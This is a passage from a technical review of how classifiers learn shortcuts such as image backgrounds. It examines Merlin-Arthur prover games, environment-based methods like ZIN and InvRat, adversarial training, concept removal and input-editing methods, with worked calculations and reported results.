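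Whether a shortcut "occurs" in an image is open to some debate, because Arthur is a neural network and may react to anything that resembles water. If a puddle or a patch of sky in a forest picture makes Arthur answer "waterbird", the picture works as a counterexample, even though a person would label its background "land". A dataset that looks perfectly confounded to a person may therefore still contain a few counterexamples that Morgana can use.

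### A thousand birds

Suppose a dataset has 500 waterbirds and 500 landbirds, and the players exchange only backgrounds. Arthur answers "waterbird" when shown water and "landbird" when shown land. As in Waterbirds, 5% of the backgrounds don't match the bird, so 25 waterbirds are on land and 25 landbirds are on water.

For these 50 images, Merlin has only a misleading background to send, so Arthur is wrong on 5% of each class. They are also the only images on which Morgana can provoke a wrong answer. Both errors, $\epsilon_c$ and $\epsilon_s$, are therefore 0.05. In this example $\kappa$, $\alpha$ and $B$ all equal 1, so the precision bound is

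$$1 - 0.05 - \frac{0.05}{1 - 0.05 + 0.05} = 0.90.$$

The true average precision is slightly higher, at $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$, because Merlin sends a background with a precision of 0.95 for 95% of the images and one with a precision of 0.05 for the other 5%.

The same calculation works for any share $m$ of mismatched backgrounds. The bound is $1 - 2m$ and the true average is $1 - 2m + 2m^2$:

| Mismatched backgrounds | Both errors | Guaranteed precision | True precision in the data |
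|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.905 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With no mismatches, the theorem implies that the background is perfectly informative. This is true of these 1,000 photographs, in which every bird on a water background is a waterbird. But Merlin and Arthur would get the same scores if they exchanged pictures of the birds instead, so completeness and soundness cannot distinguish the shortcut from the core feature. As counterexamples become rarer, the guarantee gets stronger and the shortcut gets harder to detect.

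A few counterexamples do not force Arthur to stop relying on the background either. If both selectors can send only backgrounds, 95% of the water Arthur sees comes from waterbird pictures, whichever selector sends it. With a weight of $\gamma = 0.75$ on Morgana's loss, Arthur minimizes his training loss by assigning probabilities of 0.86 to "waterbird", 0.02 to "landbird" and 0.12 to "don't know" when he sees water. $\gamma$ would have to exceed 0.95 for the probability of "waterbird" to fall below one half.

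The counterexamples matter more once the selectors can also send parts of the bird. With counterexamples in the training data, Merlin and Arthur can then reduce both errors from 5% to zero by switching from backgrounds to birds. Without them, both errors are already zero, so Merlin and Arthur have nothing to gain from switching.

### Informative or misrepresented

Wäldchen and colleagues' reply, that a feature Merlin sends is either informative or misrepresented in the data, rests on a measure of how biased the data are. For a feature $z$ and a class $l$, let

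$$d_z = \big|\,\mathbb{P}_{\text{data}}[\text{class } l \mid z] - \mathbb{P}_{\text{true}}[\text{class } l \mid z]\,\big|.$$

With two classes, $d_z$ is the same for both. If the measured errors are close to zero, almost all of Merlin's features have a precision of nearly $1 - d_z$ or more in the real world.

In the example without mismatches, every bird near water is a waterbird. If only half of the birds near water in the real world are waterbirds, $d_z$ is 0.5 and the guaranteed precision is 0.5, no better than a coin toss. The reply is therefore correct, but calculating $d_z$ requires the true distribution, and someone who had that distribution could find the shortcut without playing the game.

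Wäldchen and colleagues also show that errors measured on a test set differ from real-world errors by at most the sum of two terms. The first is sampling error, which is about 0.07 for 500 test images per class at 95% confidence. The second is the distance between the biased and the true distribution. If waterbirds are always on water in the data but only half the time in the real world, and nothing else changes, this distance is 0.5. Collecting more test images from the same source reduces only the sampling error.

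They describe a similar problem with explanation methods that hide part of an image and fill the gap with a generative model. If ships are always on water in the training data, the generator fills in water around a ship. A classifier that responds only to water then seems to recognize the ship. Merlin and Morgana avoid this mistake because they don't generate any part of the image, but they still depend on the same training photographs.

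### Two explanations of one dataset

Counterexamples may not be enough if the core feature also fails sometimes. In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) construct an example of the problem Alavi describes, in which two causal models fit the same training data but differ in which feature is spurious.

In their example, each image shows a digit with a shape and a colour, and comes from one of two equally large sources, or *environments*. In the first model, the shape determines the label, apart from random errors, and the label then influences the colour. In the second, the colour determines the label and the label influences the shape. The features agree with the label at these rates:

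| | Shape agrees | Colour agrees |
|---|---|---|
| **Shape is the core feature** | | |
| Environment 1 | 75% | 80% |
| Environment 2 | 75% | 90% |
| Both together | 75% | 85% |
| **Colour is the core feature** | | |
| Environment 1 | 80% | 85% |
| Environment 2 | 70% | 85% |
| Both together | 75% | 85% |

Once the environments are mixed, the two models give the same distribution. Shape and colour both agree with the label in 63.75% of the images, only the colour in 21.25%, only the shape in 11.25%, and neither in 3.75%. An algorithm that receives only the images and labels must treat both cases alike, so it will fail in at least one of them. Lin and colleagues prove that for any such mixture, there is another causal model that gives the same distribution but in which at least one of the spurious features is invariant, their term for a direct cause of the label.

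The example contains many counterexamples, and Morgana could use them against either feature. If the players exchange only shapes, both errors are 25% and the guaranteed precision is 0.50. If they exchange only colours, both errors are 15% and the guaranteed precision is 0.70. The game therefore favours colour in both cases, including the one where colour is the shortcut. Counterexamples show that a feature sometimes fails, but they don't show whether it will fail more often later.

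Waterbirds is easier because the bird always matches the label, while the background sometimes doesn't. A method that relies on the feature with the fewest mismatches will choose correctly there, but only because the labels contain no noise. *FiLoRA* (2026) reports that in RAVDESS, a dataset of real recordings of actors expressing emotions, superficial visual features carried about as much information about the label as the facial expressions did. This is a problem for any method that measures evidence by how much information it carries about the label, as the Merlin-Arthur theory does.

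Lin and colleagues tested several methods on coloured digits built to match each of the two models. In the test images, the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time:

| Method | Given the environments? | Accuracy when shape is core | Accuracy when colour is core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
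| Invariant risk minimization | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Training on the core feature alone | No | 72.1% | 85.0% |

Learning from Failure gives more weight to images that a simple model gets wrong. Like standard training, it does well only when colour is the core feature, whereas EIIL does well only when shape is, because EIIL depends on its reference model having learned the shortcut. Invariant risk minimization is designed to find features for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. It does well in both cases because it uses labels for the environment each image came from.

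### What the extra information has to provide

Exact environment labels are often unavailable, so Lin and colleagues use other information recorded with each example, such as the time or place of a photograph. Their method, also called ZIN, is another adversarial game. One player learns features $\Phi$ and a classifier $\omega$, while the opponent uses the extra information $Z$ to divide the data into $K$ environments and trains a separate classifier $\omega_k$ for each:

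$$\min_{\omega,\Phi}\;\max_{\rho,\,\omega_1,\dots,\omega_K}\; R(\omega,\Phi) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[R_{\rho,k}(\omega,\Phi) - R_{\rho,k}(\omega_k,\Phi)\big].$$

Here $R$ is the average loss, $\rho$ is the rule that assigns examples to environments, and $R_{\rho,k}$ is the loss in environment $k$. The penalty is large if the separate classifiers do much better than the shared one, which happens when the meaning of the features changes between environments. The opponent searches for the division that maximizes this penalty.

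Lin and colleagues prove that ZIN finds the right features under two main conditions:

- Once the core features are known, no division based on $Z$ provides further information about the label.
- For every spurious feature, some division based on $Z$ changes how the feature relates to the label.

They also show that ZIN can fail if either condition does not hold. Their proof covers choosing among or linearly combining features that are already separate, but not the general features a deep network learns from pixels.

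The first condition rules out dividing the data by label. Without it, an opponent in the digit example could put all images labelled 0 in one environment and all images labelled 1 in the other. The environment would then reveal every label, and even the core feature would seem unstable. The same problem can arise whenever the opponent builds its division only from the images and labels, as EIIL does.

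In an experiment on CelebA, the task was to recognize smiles and the spurious feature was gender. Standard training reached 47.6% on the worst test environment. ZIN got no gender labels, but its accuracy rose as Lin and colleagues provided more of the other annotations:

| Method | Accuracy in the worst test environment |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 47.6% |
| EIIL | 50.5% |
| ZIN, one annotation | 47.6% |
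| ZIN, four annotations | 63.5% |
| ZIN, seven annotations | 67.3% |
| Group DRO, with gender | 58.1% |
| Invariant risk minimization, with gender | 75.0% |

The seven annotations include blond hair, which is closely related to gender, so ZIN had indirect access to the shortcut. They also include high cheekbones, which may be partly an effect of smiling. If so, this annotation breaks the first condition, and the theory may explain less of the good result than it seems to.

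In another experiment, models were trained to identify land cover from satellite data from outside Africa, then tested on data from Africa. ZIN scored 66.1% using location and 62.5% using climate, compared with 58.3% for standard training. Lin and colleagues say ZIN scored lower with climate because climate helps predict land cover directly, which also breaks the first condition.

### Environments for a selector

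The team that introduced the rival selector for text later added environments to the selector-predictor pair in *Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). The paper starts with three features that predict the label equally well. In a beer review, for example, the passage about smell, the overall verdict and the passage about taste can each predict the smell rating. Only the passage about smell is the right evidence, but a selector that maximizes accuracy could pick any of the three.

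In a simplified version, each feature is either 0 or 1 and agrees with the label 90% of the time. The core feature influences the label, and the label influences the second feature. If the core feature equals 1 in 50% of the examples in one environment and 60% in the other, it still agrees with the label 90% of the time in both. But when the second feature equals 1, the chance that the label is also 1 rises from 90% in the first environment to 92.6% in the second, because that label is more common there. For the third feature, the chance rises to 91.2%. With enough data, even a small difference between environments can therefore expose both spurious features.

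The method, InvRat, trains a selector and two predictors. Both predictors see the selected passage $Z$, but only one of them also knows the environment $E$. If their losses are $L_i$ without the environment and $L_e$ with it, the selector minimizes

$$L_i + \lambda\, h(L_i - L_e),$$

where $h$ increases with the gap between the losses. If the selected passage is the right evidence, knowing the environment gives no advantage and the gap is zero. The predictor that knows the environment acts as the opponent. Unlike Morgana, it doesn't choose misleading evidence, and it exposes a shortcut by making better use of the same passage.

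Chang and colleagues tested this on film reviews by inserting a comma or a full stop as a cue to the label. The cue matched the label in 90% of reviews in one training environment and 70% in the other, but in only 10% and 30% in the two test environments. An ordinary selector-predictor pair selected the cue in 78.2% of test reviews and reached 72.3% accuracy. InvRat never selected it and reached 87.1%.

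An opponent from a 2019 design would have made things worse here. It tries to predict the label from the words the selector leaves out, which trains the selector to leave out nothing useful for that prediction. Chang and colleagues excluded this method from the film review test because it would have to select all the inserted punctuation.

They then used beer reviews in which the ratings for different aspects were strongly correlated. The training environments differed in how strong the correlations were. With 20 words selected from each review, the F1 scores against human annotations were:

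| Aspect | Ordinary pair | Opponent on leftover words | InvRat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 12.3 | 14.5 | 53.5 |
| Aroma | 34.3 | 35.8 | 42.6 |
| Palate | 21.6 | 22.6 | 48.0 |

InvRat also did best with 30 words, and with 10 words it was behind only on aroma, by 0.2 points. These results are much stronger evidence on dataset correlations than the A2I results, which came from reviews without the known correlations. However, Chang and colleagues chose the settings using validation data in which the inserted punctuation was uninformative and the beer ratings were less correlated. Someone who doesn't know the shortcut could not easily assemble such a validation set.

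The same problem arises when someone has to choose the environments. Chuang, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization*, used InvRat to stop a classifier from treating dialect or mentions of minority groups as signs of abuse. They defined one set of environments with a list of suspicious words and another with an automatic dialect classifier. The table shows how often the classifier wrongly flagged harmless tweets as toxic:

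| Harmless tweets that contain | No correction | Word environments | Dialect environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoffensive mentions of minorities | 8.4% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Offensive terms for minorities | 81.0% | 76.2% | 71.4% |
| Other offensive words | 63.4% | 61.1% | 57.9% |
| African American English | 16.9% | 19.6% | 14.0% |

Dialect environments reduced all four error rates, but word environments made the classifier less fair to speakers of African American English. Both sets of environments were based on biases that earlier researchers had identified, so they required much the same knowledge as group labels.

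### Environments do not replace counterexamples

If every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land in all environments, knowing the environment does not help a predictor that already sees the background. InvRat's penalty is then zero, and ZIN's second condition fails. Counterexamples must be more common in some environments than in others.

A simulation by Lin and colleagues shows how much the difference between environments matters. The shortcut agreed with the label 99.9% of the time in the first half of the training period and less often in the second half. The core feature agreed 90% of the time throughout:

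| Shortcut agreement in the second half | Standard training, worst test case | ZIN, worst test case |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 80% | 42.0% | 82.9% |
| 90% | 23.4% | 75.9% |

ZIN became less accurate as the two halves became more alike, but it remained much more accurate than standard training. If the shortcut were perfect in both halves, ZIN would have nothing to detect.

Environments therefore help determine which feature to trust when both sometimes fail. If the shortcut never fails, environments cannot replace a mask or a generated counterexample.

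### The Neural Concept Verifier

*Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) contains the most direct test of how counterexamples affect a Merlin-Arthur classifier. Its system, NCV, uses a pretrained network to turn an image into a list of concepts, such as the objects' shapes and colours. Merlin and Morgana then select a few concepts instead of pixels, and Arthur classifies the image from the selection.

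Working with concepts makes the game practical for larger images. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, NCV reached 67.0% completeness, compared with 35.1% for a version of the game that selected pixels. Soundness depended on Morgana. When Turan and colleagues trained Arthur without her, using only Merlin's selections, soundness on ImageNet fell from 99.9% to 10.4%, while completeness stayed high.

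The shortcut tests used CLEVR-Hans, a set of computer-generated scenes with simple objects. Each class has a rule, such as "contains a small cube and a small metal sphere". The training and validation images also contain shortcuts, such as grey cubes that go with a particular class, but the test images do not. The dataset has two versions, one with three classes and one with seven.

Turan and colleagues varied the share of "clean" training images, which are those without the shortcut. They compared NCV with a linear and a nonlinear classifier that used the same concepts but did not play the game. The table gives the mean test accuracy over 20 runs and the standard deviation:

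| Clean images | Linear | Nonlinear | NCV |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three classes** | | | |
| 0% | 90.54 ± 0.09 | 95.04 ± 0.96 | 94.21 ± 1.41 |
| 1% (105 images) | 91.03 ± 0.31 | 94.84 ± 0.98 | 97.11 ± 0.98 |
| 5% (525 images) | 93.34 ± 0.51 | 96.13 ± 0.71 | 98.88 ± 0.37 |
| 20% (2,100 images) | 93.46 ± 0.23 | 98.09 ± 0.51 | 98.82 ± 0.67 |
| **Seven classes** | | | |
| 0% | 85.27 ± 0.15 | 90.69 ± 1.17 | 92.23 ± 0.67 |
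| 1% (105 images) | 85.41 ± 0.17 | 92.65 ± 1.31 | 94.68 ± 0.64 |
| 5% (525 images) | 86.37 ± 0.18 | 95.19 ± 0.80 | 96.24 ± 0.71 |
| 20% (2,100 images) | 87.21 ± 0.31 | 97.00 ± 0.49 | 97.74 ± 0.28 |

With three classes and no clean images, NCV had a test accuracy of 94.21% and the nonlinear classifier 95.04%, according to the table in Turan and colleagues' paper. This contradicts their statement that NCV had the highest test accuracy in every setting. Adding 105 clean images raised NCV to 97.11%, while the nonlinear classifier stayed at about 95%. The argument about counterexamples predicts this pattern.

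The results for seven classes fit less well, because NCV was already 1.5 points ahead without any clean images. Chance is unlikely to explain that lead, which is about five standard errors. NCV's deficit with three classes and no clean images is about two standard errors. The one-standard-deviation ranges overlap in both comparisons, but they show how much single runs vary, and an average over 20 runs is much more precise.

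This lead does not necessarily contradict the argument. Even with no clean images, grey cubes may sometimes occur in scenes from other classes, which would give Morgana counterexamples. Part of the lead may also have causes other than Morgana. NCV's Arthur starts as a classifier trained without the selectors, which matches the nonlinear classifier's scores on the shortcut-free data. Arthur then trains further, and it sees only 12 of the 64 concept features at a time, which could itself reduce reliance on shortcuts. Testing NCV without Morgana would separate these effects, but the shortcut test does not include that version.

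The shortcuts in this test were also fairly weak. The nonlinear classifier reached 95% on three classes without any clean images or correction, whereas models trained the standard way on Waterbirds often misclassify a quarter or more of the worst group. The concept network had trained on the original CLEVR scenes, so it could already describe the objects before it encountered any shortcut.

Turan and colleagues did not compare NCV with group robustness methods or explanation-based regularization. A comparison would be especially useful at 1%, because someone who can identify the 105 clean images could also give them more weight or use them to refit the last layer. An annotator could instead mark the colour of the cubes as irrelevant, which requires no clean images. The results show that a small number of clean images helps NCV more than it helps an ordinary classifier, but they do not show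 that the game is the best way to use those images.

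## Which shortcuts lie within the opponent's reach?

Morgana needs counterexamples because she can only hide parts of an image. Other opponents can alter pixels, remove information from a network's internal representation or repaint a background, so they can produce evidence that no training image contains. What they can expose still depends on which changes they may make. If $T$ is the set of permitted changes, training solves

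$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{t\in T}\, \ell(\theta;\, t(x),\, y)\Big].$$

Suppose no change in $T$ alters the background. A classifier that uses only the background then has the same loss with or without the opponent, so the opponent does nothing to move it toward using the bird. If $T$ also contains changes that obscure the bird, the opponent does harm by making the background the more reliable feature during training.

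### Small changes to pixels

The best-known opponent in machine learning makes changes to an image that a person would hardly notice but that cause the classifier to give a wrong answer. Adversarial training gives the classifier such images, with their correct labels, throughout training. A budget $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change, which can be measured as the largest absolute change in any one pixel value ($\ell_\infty$), the sum of the absolute changes ($\ell_1$), or the square root of the sum of their squares ($\ell_2$).

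The opponent's budget keeps the label correct, but it also prevents the opponent from reversing large shortcuts. Suppose a bird classifier measures the shape of the bill, which contributes ±0.1, and the overall colour of the background, which contributes ±1. An opponent that can shift each feature by 0.2 can change the bill's contribution from 0.1 to −0.1, but it can only lower the background's from 1 to 0.8. A classifier trained against this opponent does best by relying on the background.

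Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, analysed this problem for linear regression. For a model with weights $\theta$ and an attack with an $\ell_p$ budget, the largest squared error the opponent can cause is

$$\big(\,|y - \theta\cdot x| + \epsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\big)^2, \qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1.$$

The attack therefore adds $\epsilon\|\theta\|_q$ to the error, and the model can limit the damage by choosing weights for which $\|\theta\|_q$ is small. Suppose the bird and the background predict the label equally well, so that the following three models have the same error without an attack:

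| Weights (bird, background) | Damage under $\ell_1$ | Under $\ell_2$ | Under $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon$ |
| (0.5, 0.5) | $0.5\epsilon$ | $0.71\epsilon$ | $\epsilon$ |
| (0, 0.1), with background values ten times as large | $0.1\epsilon$ | $0.1\epsilon$ | $0.1\epsilon$ |

Under $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$, a model that also uses the background forces the opponent to spread its budget over two features. Under $\ell_\infty$, the opponent can shift every feature by the full amount without using more of its budget, so the model gains nothing by spreading its weight. Under all three budgets, training favors a background with large values because it needs little weight. Puli and colleagues found the same preference for large-valued features in standard training, and an opponent with a small budget strengthens it.

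Moayeri and colleagues then tested twenty image networks that had been through adversarial training on ImageNet. The set combined two network sizes, two kinds of budget ($\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$) and five budget sizes. They compared these networks with standard ones on five benchmarks:

- On ImageNet-9, they measured how much accuracy falls when an object's new background comes from a random class instead of its own. The fall was larger than for standard networks in nine of the ten $\ell_2$ networks and five of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks. For the larger network with the strongest $\ell_2$ attack, accuracy fell by 18.9% of its value, compared with 9.7% for the standard network.
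- On Waterbirds, all ten $\ell_2$ networks and six of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks had a larger gap between images with matching and mismatched backgrounds.
- On RIVAL10 and Salient ImageNet-1M, they added noise either to the object or to the rest of the image. Training with $\ell_2$ attacks made networks relatively less sensitive to the object on both. Training with $\ell_\infty$ attacks did so only on RIVAL10.
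- On ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual places and positions, the adversarially trained networks lost more accuracy than their lower ImageNet scores would predict. They showed no such extra loss on blurred or noisy images, which leave the link between object and background intact.

The evidence is strong for $\ell_2$ attacks and mixed for $\ell_\infty$ attacks. The Waterbirds result is also indirect, because the networks were trained against attacks only on ImageNet, and Moayeri and colleagues then fitted a new last layer to Waterbirds without any attack. The result shows that adversarial training can produce features that favour backgrounds, but it does not test an opponent that attacks a Waterbirds classifier.

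Another of their experiments shows why success against such an opponent is weak evidence that a classifier has stopped using shortcuts. They tinted small photographs slightly red or green depending on the class. The more strongly the tint correlated with the class in training, the more accurate the networks were under attack, as long as the test images were tinted the same way.

### When pixel changes help

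An $\ell_\infty$ opponent can also reduce reliance on a shortcut. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) study a simplified, two-stage form of adversarial training. They fit a classifier to clean data, shift every training example in the direction that most hurts this classifier, and fit a second classifier to the shifted data. They compare the two classifiers on test data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

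Their analysis depends on how often the shortcut agrees with the label and on how well each feature separates the classes. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the second classifier does better in two situations:

- The shortcut agrees with the label only moderately often. The benefit then holds over a wide range of separations.
- The shortcut agrees almost always, but the core feature separates the classes better than the shortcut does.

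If the shortcut almost always agrees and also separates the classes better, both kinds of budget make the classifier worse. Experiments with $\ell_2$ showed no consistent gains.

A calculation with a standard linear classifier gives the same pattern. Suppose positive feature values favour the correct label, and the bird feature averages 1. The background feature is 1 when it agrees with the label, which happens 70% of the time, and −1 otherwise, so it averages 0.4. Each feature also has random noise with variance 1. The classifier weights each feature by its average divided by its within-class variance, and that variance is 1 for the bird and 1.84 for the background. An $\ell_\infty$ attack shifts both features by the same amount, here 0.1, while an $\ell_2$ attack of comparable size shifts each feature in proportion to its weight.

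| Training data | Bird average | Background average | Background weight relative to bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| After $\ell_\infty$ attack | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| After $\ell_2$ attack | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.23 |

The $\ell_\infty$ attack reduces the background's average by a quarter but the bird's by only a tenth. Now suppose the background agrees 95% of the time and has a value of ±2, so its average is 1.8. The same attack reduces this average by only 6%, so the classifier relies on the background more than before.

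Wang and colleagues confirmed their analysis with linear classifiers on synthetic data with two features. Ordinary adversarial training, which updates the attack at every step, gave similar results on the same kind of data. The researchers acknowledge that separation is hard to measure in real data. Someone with a set of photographs therefore cannot easily tell whether an $\ell_\infty$ opponent would reduce or increase reliance on a shortcut.

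### Removing an attribute from the network's representation

Another kind of opponent never touches the input. It tries to predict a named attribute, such as the background, from the network's internal representation of an image. If it fails, the hope is that the representation no longer contains the attribute, so the classifier cannot use it. The usual training method is *gradient reversal*:

1. A network called the encoder turns the image into a list of numbers, the representation.
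2. One classifier predicts the label from this list, and the opponent predicts the attribute from the same list.
3. Both adjust their own weights to make better predictions.
4. Each also sends a gradient back to the encoder, which shows how changes in the encoder's weights would affect that player's loss. The program multiplies the opponent's gradient by $-\lambda$ before it reaches the encoder.
5. The encoder therefore moves in a direction that helps the classifier and hinders the opponent.

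For the encoder's weights $\theta$ and a step size $\eta$, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{label}}}{\partial \theta} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{attribute}}}{\partial \theta}\right).$$

Suppose the two gradients for one weight are −0.3 and −0.5, so raising the weight would help both players. Ordinary training would raise it. With $\lambda = 1$, the combined gradient is −0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2, and the weight goes down. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the combined gradient is −0.3 + 0.25 = −0.05, and the weight goes up.

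This opponent can reach attributes with no fixed place in the input, such as the colour cast of a medical image or the dialect of a text. But someone has to name the attribute and label it in the training data, so the method cannot reveal an unknown shortcut.

It also has trouble when the attribute and the label are correlated. In Waterbirds, an opponent that sees only the type of bird can predict the background 95% of the time, compared with 74% for always answering "land". To reduce the opponent to guessing, the encoder would have to discard information about the bird type as well. Giving the four groups equal weight would remove the correlation, but that is already a group robustness method.

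Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, show that the method can fail even when separate parts of the representation hold the core feature and the unwanted attribute, and each part is enough for its own task. A classifier trained to maximize its margin, the distance between its decision boundary and the nearest examples, may still use both parts.

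Their example is a classifier that should predict a person's profession without using gender. The numbers below show how this can fail. The encoder must reduce each person to a single number, and both players predict from the sign of that number.

| Person | Profession feature | Gender feature | Profession only | 0.9 × profession + 0.44 × gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.34 |
| B | 2 | −1 | 2 | 1.36 |
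| C | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.34 |
| D | −2 | 1 | −2 | −1.36 |

In both versions, the sign of the score gives the right profession for all four people but matches gender for only two, so the opponent can only guess gender from it. But the smallest distance of any score from zero is 1 in the version that uses only profession and 1.34 in the mixed version. Training for a large margin therefore favors the mixed version, which also uses gender. That version would give a new person with a profession feature of 0.3 and a gender feature of −1 a score of −0.17, and so the wrong profession.

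Kumar and colleagues also studied null-space projection, which trains a classifier to predict the attribute and then deletes the direction that classifier uses. P-ClArC deletes a direction in much the same way. Because the attribute classifier may use core features, deleting its direction can damage those features or mix them with the attribute. Repeating the deletion enough times can erase everything in the representation.

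The experiments covered synthetic data and three text tasks. As the link between label and attribute grew stronger, null-space projection removed more of the core features, until the classifier did no better than chance. Applying it to a classifier that had not used the attribute at all made the classifier either start using the attribute or lose accuracy. Adversarial training did not remove the attribute completely, and on most of the datasets it left about as much as standard training did. The proofs assume linear layers on top of a fixed network, so they do not rule out success with a fully trainable one. But they show that an opponent's failure to predict an attribute is not evidence that the classifier has stopped relying on it.

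### Opponents that edit the input

An *edit*, such as a background swap, is a change to an input that is meant to alter a suspected shortcut and leave the label correct. Edits can be much larger than small pixel changes, and they can supply counterexamples that the data lack. Alavi built a method on them called PEEL (Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn):

1. Someone, or a program, proposes kinds of edit, such as background swaps or watermark removal.
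2. The method applies them to held-out images, and a validator rejects edits that changed the object itself.
3. It measures how far each kind of edit moves the classifier's score, compared with harmless changes such as mirroring the image.
4. It audits 50 accepted edits of each kind that stands out and drops any kind that may change the label too often.
5. It retrains the classifier on images in which the remaining edits randomize the suspected shortcuts, and repeats the process until nothing new stands out.

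PEEL measures changes in the score because counting wrong answers can miss shortcuts that support one another, as Alavi's experiment with eight planted shortcuts showed.

### Why removing one shortcut can strengthen another

In practice the edits cover only some of the shortcuts. Alavi analysed what happens then in a simple model where each feature either agrees or disagrees with the label. A feature that agrees with probability $p$ gets the weight

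$$s = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Randomizing a shortcut reduces its weight to zero and leaves the other weights as they were. For an image whose core feature is intact, the classifier is right if and only if

$$s_{\text{core}} + \sum_{\text{agreeing}} s_j - \sum_{\text{disagreeing}} s_j > 0,$$

where the sums include only shortcuts that the edits do not cover. In one of Alavi's examples, the core feature agrees 80% of the time, which gives it a weight of 1.39. Three shortcuts agree 95%, 88% and 60% of the time. Let us call them the background, the watermark and the border. Their weights are 2.94, 1.99 and 0.41.

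| Shortcuts randomized in training | Total if only the watermark disagrees | Total if all three disagree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.74 (right) | −3.96 (wrong) |
| Background | −0.20 (wrong) | −1.01 (wrong) |
| Background and watermark | 1.79 (right) | 0.98 (right) |

On images with a misleading watermark, the background had helped outweigh the watermark. Randomizing the background removes that help, so the classifier now gets these images wrong. This is the *Whac-a-Mole effect*. In Alavi's model, covering more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy, but it can lower accuracy for a particular group. The last row also shows that the edits need not cover every shortcut, as long as the core feature outweighs all the uncovered ones combined.

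Alavi found the same effect in photographs, using a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second shortcut. Randomizing the background lowered accuracy on images where only the watermark was misleading from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomizing the watermark lowered accuracy on images where only the background was misleading from 91.9% to 86.2%. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 66.5% in all three cases, to 93.4% with the background randomized, 85.8% with the watermark randomized, and 98.2% with both randomized.

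The effect was much larger in the pictures of cats and dogs with eight shortcuts. Randomizing four of the shortcuts lowered average accuracy from 89.7% to 47.3% on the groups where only the other four were misleading.

In a related test with four shortcuts, the simple model correctly predicted the direction of 98% of the significant changes in group accuracy. But it predicted no change for groups whose misleading shortcuts were all covered, and these groups lost 8.5 points on average. In these groups, the remaining shortcuts had been compensating for a weak core feature.

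UrbanCars, a benchmark that Li, Evtimov and colleagues introduced in 2023, was made to study this effect. It shows cars in city or country scenes next to a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The classifier has to tell urban cars from country cars by their body type, and in training the scene and the object each match the car 95% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each method loses when one or both are misleading:

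| Method | Misleading scene | Misleading object | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | −8.3 | −10.1 | −61.4 |
| JTT | −1.2 | −16.4 | −16.5 |
| Group DRO | −6.8 | −4.3 | −10.7 |
| DFR | −4.8 | −3.4 | −3.6 |
| PEEL, exact edits | −0.5 | −2.1 | +0.5 |

JTT nearly removes reliance on the scene but appears to increase reliance on the object, although its results vary by several points between runs. Testing shortcuts one at a time is risky because standard training (first row) loses about ten points when either feature alone is misleading, but more than sixty when both are.

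The same problem limits a guarantee that Alavi proves for PEEL. The guarantee bounds the error on images with any single kind of edit from the tested set, but not on images with several edits at once. In one simulation, the error was 33% when one shortcut was reversed, 28% when another was, and 100% when both were.

### When an edit changes the label

A background swap that accidentally turns a landbird into a waterbird teaches the classifier that the bird is unreliable. Alavi calls such an edit a *false accept* if the validator lets it through with its old label. If a share $\delta$ of the edited images are false accepts, every group in the simple model stays correct only while

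$$\delta < \delta^* = \frac{p-\sigma(R)}{2p-1}, \qquad \sigma(R)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-R}}.$$

Here $p$ is how often the core feature agrees with the label, and $R$ is the total weight of the uncovered shortcuts. In the three-shortcut example, if the edits cover the background and the watermark, only the border remains. Then $R = 0.41$ and $\sigma(R) = 0.6$, so the tolerance $\delta^*$ is $(0.8-0.6)/0.6$, or one third. Covering the border too raises the tolerance to one half. If the edits cover only the background, $\delta^*$ is negative because the model gets the worst group wrong even with a perfect validator.

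The tolerance was much lower in photographs. For the watermarked birds, Alavi had predicted a tolerance of 10% with only the background covered and 50% with both shortcuts covered. Both predictions failed. With only the background covered, 5% false accepts lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. Alavi then adjusted the formula to account for only 21% of the birds being waterbirds. The new tolerances of 3% and 21% matched the results, but the adjusted formula needs a new test because Alavi already knew those results.

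In the extreme case, a single bad edit can make a classifier stop using the bird. Suppose every training waterbird is on water, every landbird is on land, and the edits change only watermarks, except for one that accidentally replaces a waterbird with a landbird. If the validator accepts that edit, the training set contains a landbird on water labeled "waterbird". A classifier that ignores watermarks can't distinguish this image from a real landbird on water, so if it fits the bad edit, it must misclassify the real bird. In Alavi's linear model, the weight on the bird eventually falls to zero, as does accuracy on birds with the wrong background.

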